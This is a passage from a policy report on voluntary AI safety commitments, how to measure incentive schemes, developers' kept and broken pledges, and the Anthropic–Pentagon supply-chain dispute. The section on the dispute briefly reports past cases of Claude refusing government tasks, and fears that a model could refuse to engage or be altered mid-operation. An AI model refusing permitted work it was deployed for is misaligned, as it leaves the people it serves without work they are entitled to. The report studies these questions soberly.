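The methods that worked for factories need many companies and many events. Li and colleagues had 21,741 yearly observations of individual facilities. If ten frontier developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a scheme halved it, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years would be about 37% without the scheme and 61% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the scheme had halved the risk rather than done nothing.

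Researchers would have to measure something more frequent, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards in a fixed number of hours. Counting the incidents developers report would be a mistake, for the same reason Levine avoided injury logs. A developer that joins a scheme and starts monitoring its agents properly will discover more incidents, so it could look less safe than one that doesn't monitor them properly. Test results are limited too, because nobody knows how closely they track the risk of catastrophe.

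There are also too few developers to match each member with a similar non-member. A better plan would compare each developer with itself. Suppose a scheme rewards four measures: testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting models from theft, containing agents during tests and fixing reported flaws quickly. The operator could run the comparison as follows:

1. Before announcing the scheme, outside testers score every developer on all four measures.
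2. Each developer that joins gets the measures in a random order, with a new one becoming due, and earning its reward, every six months.
3. The testers keep scoring all four measures without knowing which are due.
4. Researchers compare the progress on measures that are due with the progress on those that are not.

If scores rise by 20 points on the measures that are due and by 12 points on the others, the scheme's estimated effect is 8 points, and the other 12 would probably have happened anyway. Both figures come from the same companies over the same months, so neither a developer's carefulness nor industry-wide improvement can explain the difference. Eight developers would provide 32 start dates to study, but that is still only enough to detect a large effect.

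Developers could exaggerate the effect by moving engineers from a measure that is not yet due to one that is, or by delaying planned work until it earned a reward. A new security team that helped with several measures at once would hide some of the effect. Collecting each developer's budgets and plans before the announcement would help reveal delays, and counting the staff on each measure would reveal transfers. The operator should also score developers that decline to join or fail to qualify, because leaving out such firms made OSHA's figures so hard to interpret.

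The White House accord does not allow this kind of comparison, because its signatories share the same deadlines and their separate auditors may not produce comparable results. Outsiders could still record a starting point by testing the companies' models before the internal standards fall due at the end of January. But the estimate would exclude any work the companies did between signing and the first test.

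## Have AI developers kept voluntary commitments when keeping them was costly?

Frontier developers have been making public safety promises since 2023. Their record shows which promises they kept and what happened when one became burdensome, but it provides little evidence of how much the promises changed their behaviour, because there is no measured baseline for comparison.

### The 2023 White House commitments

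In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight promises to the Biden administration. They promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

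Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

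The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were a better fit for the commitments, which would be a selection effect.

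Companies did best on labelling audio and images, averaging 92%. Those that don't make audio or image models got the points automatically, which raised the average, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. The worst score was for protecting model weights, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators.

Some of the individual indicators are more informative than the averages. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps to promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information, and only those two had tested their models for every kind of risk listed in the commitments.

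The study's main limitation is that it counts any measure a company did not disclose as one it did not take. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company with excellent defences against theft has good reason not to describe them. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how well companies protected their models. The low scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws are harder to explain by non-disclosure, because a secret reward scheme would attract no reports. Those scores averaged 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

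The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also acted against it. This was partly because the commitments were worded vaguely, since nobody can say exactly when a company has "empowered" its safety team. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within about six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

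These scores are out of date because they describe the leading models of 2024 and practices that the companies have since revised, some of them several times.

### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic had published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed. METR lists nine more published by December 2025, from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published one ten months after the deadline.

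METR also compared what the twelve frameworks contain.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A policy for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
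| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Halting is the biggest sacrifice a framework could require of a developer, and a third of the frameworks set no conditions for halting development. All twelve companies kept the right to rewrite their frameworks. But these counts cover only what the companies wrote down, and they predate the changes of 2026.

The best source on what has happened since is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, publishes twice a year. In the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June.

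| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The reviewers found the newer frameworks more complete but hard to enforce. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's own safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who besides the executives could stop a release. xAI has no procedure linking its release decisions to whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Mistral and Z.ai both signed the commitments in Seoul, but the institute was still asking them to publish full frameworks.

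The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

These grades are expert opinions, and they depend partly on whether a company agrees with the institute. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Mistral, which did not answer the survey, told AFP that the index does not suit a developer of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The finding about pause pledges depends less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

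### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, after both team leaders had resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work into its other research. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote when he left that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. His account fits Arbel's estimate that the team ended up with 1% to 2%.

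Outsiders could not check the 20% figure because they did not know OpenAI's total compute or what would count towards the pledge. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could fall behind for years without visibly breaking it. Arbel's figure is unaudited, and OpenAI could argue that safety work elsewhere in the company should count. Still, the team lasted less than one of its four planned years, and it lacked compute, which OpenAI's products also needed.

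### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have made their commitments depend partly on what their competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has written that its use of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

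Meta's framework could have the same effect because of how it defines its thresholds. In the passage that METR quotes, they depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival's model offers an attacker the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe. OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological weapons instead compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't change whether OpenAI's model has crossed it. The separate clause could still change what OpenAI does next.

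The argument for these clauses is that a developer who keeps expensive safeguards after a rival has dropped them loses customers without making anyone safer. This is fairly convincing for misuse, since a criminal needs only one unprotected model. It is much less convincing for models that might escape their developers' control, because each badly contained model adds a separate danger.

The clauses also make careful developers' safeguards depend on what careless developers do. If four companies each reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a rival does, one reckless release could be grounds for the other three to relax theirs. How much this matters depends on the conditions attached. OpenAI's conditions are fairly demanding on paper, but OpenAI decides whether they have been met.

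### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which has no such unconditional promise.

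Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post on the same day. It had expected other companies and governments to act once a model crossed a threshold, but the tests were too ambiguous to persuade them. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also wrote that the federal government had moved slowly and was putting competitiveness first, and that one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the higher levels alone. According to a RAND report it cited, the strictest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

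The company said that defining the higher levels loosely enough to always comply would have defeated the purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means it dropped the promise before it had to choose whether to keep it.

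The remaining commitments are conditional. The first two rows below apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic has a significant lead | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead |
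| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from the other three. People who worry about an AI race consider this situation the most likely, and it is also the one in which a developer would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause.

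Anthropic also added a requirement to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it grades itself on but says are not hard commitments. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, it must explain the comparison and get approval from its board and an oversight trust. These rules make a decision to continue more visible, but none of them requires the company to stop. Anthropic can also change the rules itself, and it lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

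#### What the critics say

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise. But he argues that people had relied on it, and that breaking it makes later agreements between labs and governments harder to trust. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf says that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, and that the company was now dropping its "veneer of safety".

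The largest protest came in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The organisers cited the February change as one of their three charges, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, as well as some people who want AI built as fast as possible. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic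 IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and explained at length. "Quietly" better describes another step Anthropic is accused of taking. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a charge by the critic Nathan Calvin that the company wrote a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. California's law requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably not enforceable under that law.

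The protest does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, it drew over 1,000 signatures within days, but the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record. The newsletter also suggests that criticism had been mild until then because researchers who criticise the company risk their grants and careers. It claims that Anthropic's leaders provide nearly all the funding for AI safety work. The Center is hardly neutral here, but if the claim is even partly right, the people best able to notice a broken promise have a reason to keep quiet about it.

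### Do developers keep only the promises that pay?

The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* takes the cynical view that Anthropic kept its promises only when it could afford to. It compares Anthropic's valuation when the company promised to pause, about $4 billion, with its valuation when it withdrew that promise, $380 billion. The post acknowledges that this timing doesn't prove a connection, but a six-month pause would cost the larger company far more.

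The next table sorts the main promises by what they cost a developer to keep. The costs are rough judgements.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what models can do (2023) | Very low, and good advertising | All 16 companies did |
| Reward people who report flaws (2023) | Low | Eight of 16 showed no evidence of it |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Low | 12 of 20 had by December 2025 |
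| Add safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | Moderate | In place since May 2025 |
| Protect model weights (2023) | High | 11 of 16 showed no evidence of it |
| Give a safety team 20% of computing power (OpenAI) | High | OpenAI dissolved the team within a year |
| Pause alone if safeguards fall short | Very high | Four leading developers weakened or withdrew it |

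The bottom of the table supports the cynical view, as does Anthropic's own account. Anthropic says that it could put the May 2025 safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs", but that this might not be true of the next levels. It kept its promise for the May 2025 level and withdrew it for the levels it expected to find too expensive. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

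Military work follows a similar pattern. Banning it costs a developer little revenue until the armed forces become a serious customer. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence partnerships.

Cost alone doesn't explain the results at the top of the table. Paying people to report flaws is cheap and useful to the company, yet half the signatories showed no sign of doing it. Writing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model, but eight companies that had promised one didn't publish it. Some promises seem to lapse because nobody inside the company is responsible for keeping them and nobody outside asks about them.

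Developers have also made some expensive choices in favour of caution, and most of the examples come from Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is the best counterexample, because the limits were already in place when keeping them became costly. Its weakness is that a developer can hold to a restriction in a contract dispute and still be unable to tell whether a customer respects it. When reporters later asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike during the Iran war, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

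Anthropic also gave up sales in April when it restricted Mythos, its bug-finding model, to a few trusted organisations. Amodei listed that decision among the company's costly choices when he answered Calvin's criticism in October, along with aggressive filtering of biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

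Most items on Amodei's list are decisions, not earlier promises that Anthropic kept under pressure. They are evidence that its leaders will sometimes give up money for safety, but weaker evidence that an outsider can rely on what the company says it will do next year. The cynical view is also flawed, because almost any sacrifice can be redescribed as good for the brand. It is testable only if its proponents predict which promises will fail, and the ones to watch are those becoming harder to keep.

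The most recent case is the hardest to classify. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved its alignment standards and the protection of its model weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company was also moving dozens of employees from building new models to security and monitoring.

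Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it paused alone, without being sure that its rivals would follow. The cost may have been modest, since six weeks is short and the share price rose 8% around the announcement, though one day's trading is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay. The pause also came less than two weeks after the protest over the share sale, so concern for the company's reputation may have contributed. Rivals have little reason to slow down too, because Anthropic had not promised this pause and they cannot count on another.

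## Which rewards have been large enough to change what firms do?

Developers have tended to drop safety promises that became expensive, so a voluntary scheme needs a reward large enough to make them worth keeping. Governments have offered many kinds of reward in other industries.

| Programme | What a company must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| HITECH Act (US, 2009) | Use a certified electronic record system for specified tasks | Several years of payments, followed by penalties for hospitals that held out |
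| Orphan Drug Act (US, 1983) | Test a drug for a rare disease and win approval for it | A tax credit for the trials, then seven years in which no rival can sell the same drug for that disease |
| Priority review vouchers (US, 2007) | Win approval for a drug for certain neglected or rare diseases | A faster government decision on another drug, which the company can sell to someone else |
| C-TPAT (US, 2001) | Meet customs officials' criteria for securing cargo | Fewer inspections and shorter waits at the border |
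| Cyber Essentials (UK, 2014) | Obtain a certificate for five basic security controls | The right to bid for certain government contracts |
| Baldrige Award (US, 1987) | Convince judges that it is exceptionally well managed | Public recognition, but no prize money |

### Paying hospitals to adopt electronic records

The HITECH Act provides the best evidence that money can change what organisations do. The American Hospital Association (2017) puts the incentive programme at $27 billion. About $21 billion of that went to acute care hospitals, according to Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption*. There are fewer than 5,000 such hospitals, so each received more than $4 million on average.

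Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals eligible for payments for adopting electronic records with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives their figures for how fast adoption grew.

| Hospitals | Growth per year before the payments | Growth per year after | Change |
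|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

If eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up by the same 3.2 points, the programme added about 7.8 points a year. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports that the effect was strong at for-profit hospitals, whose motives are closest to those of AI companies.

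The comparison is good but imperfect, because ineligible hospitals may have had less use for these systems and so adopted them more slowly anyway. The act also included penalties from the start, though they took effect only in the 2015 fiscal year. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, then withheld a quarter of the annual payment increase from hospitals that did not comply, and three quarters by 2017. Hospitals knew the penalties were coming, so the study measures the combined effect of the payments and the threat of penalties.

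A few million dollars did not cover the full cost of a record system at a large hospital, but the payment only had to exceed the cost minus the system's value to the hospital. Hospitals did little more than the programme specified. Its early rules required little sharing of records between hospitals, and doctors complained for years afterwards that different hospitals' systems could not exchange data.

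### Rewards for developing unprofitable drugs

The Orphan Drug Act originally gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases, and Congress cut this to a quarter from 2018. Companies receive the credit while they are still spending on the drug. The Act also gives them seven years of market exclusivity, which starts only after approval and is worth more if the drug has more buyers.

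Arbel notes that hundreds of orphan drugs have won approval since the act. That number alone does not show how many approvals the act caused, since genetics and biotechnology also advanced. In a 2008 study, the economist Wesley Yin looked at new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases and found a lasting increase for the more common of these diseases but a much more limited response for the rarest. This pattern is consistent with the size of the reward, because a company still has to recover the other half of its trial costs from sales, and sales for a disease with very few patients may never cover them.

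Yin later found that some of the response to the act came from drugs for narrow subdivisions of common diseases, which companies could count as rare. The patients may well have benefited, but part of the subsidy went to markets that Congress had not considered neglected. A credit for AI safety research would give companies a similar reason to reclassify other work as safety research.

Priority review vouchers cost the government much less. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a priority application in about six months instead of ten, and a company expecting large sales will pay a lot to save those four months. The first voucher sold for $67.5 million in 2014, and another sold for $350 million in 2015. Prices then settled near $100 million for several years.

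Even so, the vouchers seem to have had little effect on what companies develop. A 2019 study by Thomas Hwang, Florence Bourgeois and Aaron Kesselheim found no change in how many drugs for rare childhood diseases began or completed clinical testing, although more moved from the first phase of trials to the second. When GAO reviewed the programmes in 2020, it found few studies, and those showed little or no effect. Drug companies told GAO that the vouchers influenced their decisions, but usually as one factor among several.

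The timing of the reward probably explains much of this. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, so a $100 million voucher is worth about $10 million to a company deciding whether to begin trials, and less after discounting for the years of waiting. Developing a drug commonly costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The vouchers also reward some work that companies had already done. Novartis earned the first one in 2009 for a malaria drug already in wide use abroad.

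### Faster customs checks and access to contracts

The Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) began two months after the attacks of September 2001. Importers and carriers that secure their supply chains get fewer inspections, which reduces their delays at the border. The programme has attracted more than 11,000 members, which handle over half of US imports by value.

Nobody has shown that C-TPAT made cargo safer, partly because terrorist attacks on cargo are too rare to measure a change. It is also unclear whether members got the reward. GAO reported in 2017 that, because of faulty data, the customs agency could not tell whether it had inspected members' shipments less often. A company has little reason to keep paying for locks and background checks if its shipments wait as long as everyone else's.

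Frontier developers cannot currently get the same reward, because no US agency has to approve their models before release, which leaves no review to speed up. If Congress made testing by CAISI compulsory and developers had to wait for it, priority could become a substantial reward, but offering it would also give officials a reason to tolerate delays for everyone else.

Since October 2014 the UK government has excluded companies without a Cyber Essentials certificate from some contracts, mainly those that involve sensitive or personal information. The certificate covers firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software and prompt updates. A very small company can get the basic certificate for a few hundred pounds plus the cost of fixing any faults, so even a modest contract can cover the expense. For the basic certificate, an outside body reviews the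 company's own answers, while a more expensive version includes technical tests.

The UK government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. Much of that difference could arise because more careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls. Only a few per cent of British businesses follow the scheme. Access to contracts is a strong incentive for companies that want them, but it gives other companies no reason to join.

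### Where the Baldrige Award's 820-to-1 ratio comes from

Arbel uses the Baldrige Award as evidence that prestige alone can change companies, citing an analysis that put its benefits at roughly 820 times its cost. The economists Albert Link and John Scott produced this figure in 2011 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award. In a survey, they asked organisations that had applied since 2006 to estimate what the programme was worth to them, then compared the estimated benefits for the 273 applicants with the cost of running the programme.

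This method cannot show that the award improved management. Applicants were judging the value of a process they had chosen and worked hard on, and nobody compared them with similar organisations that had not applied. The ratio is so large partly because the award costs very little to run. An earlier study by the same economists, using a different survey and method, found a ratio of 207 to 1.

The number of applicants is a more direct measure of how much companies want the prize. Applications peaked at 106 in 1991 and had fallen to 39 by 2012, when many of the applicants were hospitals. Prestige may still motivate engineers at AI companies, who compete for status more openly than most managers. But an award with about three winners a year gives little incentive to a developer that has no chance of winning.

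### What a reward is worth to a frontier developer

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The $10 million tax credit in Haykel's example would equal about 80 minutes of that revenue. At the end of June, only two companies outside banking held more cash than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

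Comparing a reward with a company's revenue can mislead, though. A $10 million reward for safety work that costs $5 million is worth taking however rich the company is, provided someone senior notices it. Measures that delay a new model are harder to reward adequately, because the cost of delay grows with the company's sales.

Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%, and half of the extra revenue would go to computing power and other costs of serving customers. Each day of delay would then cost $184 million × 0.10 × 0.5, or about $9.2 million in profit. The next table shows the cost for other revenue increases.

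| Extra revenue from the new model | Profit lost per day of delay | Delay that $100 million would cover | Cost of a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.6 million | 22 days | $190 million |
| 10% | $9.2 million | 11 days | $390 million |
| 50% | $46 million | 2 days | $1.9 billion |

Several realistic rewards are worth about $100 million, including a typical priority review voucher and a year's protection from a 2% chance of losing a $5 billion lawsuit. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million in revenue over two years, or $100 million in profit at the same margin. Any of these could pay for a week or so of extra testing before a moderately important release, but not for months of delay.

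The last row of the table is plausible. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, although new models were only one reason. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had already slowed. The estimates also leave out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and stay there. But a developer with no spare chips may gain less from an early release, since the new model has to take computing power from the old ones.

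A government could pay more. HITECH's $21 billion was about 2.5% of US hospitals' annual revenue at the time. The same share of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be about $1.7 billion. That would cover a long delay in the first two rows of the table, but it is hard to imagine Congress paying it to one of the world's most valuable companies. Cash is therefore better suited to measures that can run alongside development, such as outside testing and protection against theft.

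### Rewards that are hard to buy

A government can also offer things that developers cannot easily buy, most obviously computing power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that spending $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter took Anthropic from an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before to a loss of $567 million. A company that pays this much to get chips quickly would probably value early access to them more than a tax credit of the same nominal size.

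A share of a government research cluster would make little difference to Anthropic's main business, because the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The share could matter more to an internal safety team that has to compete with product teams for chips, as OpenAI's did. A larger allocation would attract the whole company, but in the race model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power can make a disaster more likely.

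Rewarding developers with faster permits for electricity and data centres has a similar problem. Governments control many of the permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centres, and a faster decision could bring a new site into use months earlier. Like the priority review voucher, this reward would be worth a lot to the developer and cost the public little. But it would also speed up AI development, so the benefits of the safety measures would have to outweigh the lost time. Officials would also find the reward hard to take back once the developer had built the data centre.

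Faster security clearances are a reward more specific to the government. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company could not have paid to skip it. Arbel's proposed charter would speed up the process for developers that lead on safety, which would be worth a lot to a company that wants classified work but almost nothing to one that sells only to consumers.

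Classified information about threats to a company's own systems has broader appeal. Every frontier developer has reason to want warning that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal its models, and only governments can supply some of that information. The reward itself improves safety because it helps developers protect their models. But a government that shared warnings only with participants would leave other developers more vulnerable to theft, and the public would bear much of the harm if a thief misused a stolen model. Officials could share urgent warnings with every developer and reserve regular briefings and technical help for participants.

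### When the buyer objects to the safeguards

Government contracts are among the rewards large enough to change what firms do, but Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) shows that they can also penalise safety restrictions. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the military always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department granted a Top Secret clearance and a $200 million agreement while those terms were in force.

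In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. As the district court later observed, the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

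Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). The formal designation in March was narrower. It affected customers only when they used Claude directly in work for the department, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

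#### The two accounts

The department holds that the military, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a March memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company had questioned how the military used its technology and had taken the dispute to the press. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk to operations, even if it never intends sabotage.

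Anthropic explained its two restrictions in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, saying that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It added that, to the best of its knowledge, the restrictions had not affected any government mission. It also told the court that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

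#### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation and the wider bans were unlawful because the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

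On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage". The court also relied on past cases in which Claude had refused government tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product.

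On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

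#### Which safeguards a government will reward

Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). No court has confirmed that figure, and the company still grew fast enough to complete a record share sale. A developer that earned most of its income from the Pentagon could hardly have refused it. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials warned that other developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the department can designate a company over any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

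Contracts could still reward safety after the dispute, but for a narrower range of measures. A military buyer has its own reasons to want models that are secure against theft and behave predictably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require independent audits when they buy frontier AI, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. Such audits would serve the Pentagon's stated interest in reliable systems. A buyer has less reason to reward limits on its own use of a model, because it would be giving up uses it may want.

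Developers will mainly worry about whether a safeguard that wins a contract this year could count against them under the next defence secretary. Congress could reduce that risk by barring agencies from punishing a company for its published safety restrictions, while still letting them choose another supplier. Judge Lin made a similar distinction when she wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier but not to impose the broader penalties.

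## What the body running a scheme must be able to check

A reward encourages safety only if someone can tell whether the developer earned it. In the model of joining and shirking, this ability determines p, the chance of catching a shirker. To keep p high, the operator has to write requirements specific enough to check, gain access to models and records, run tests that find real faults, and act when a developer fails. In frontier AI, it also has to keep pace with developers' model releases.

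### Where other security regimes fell short

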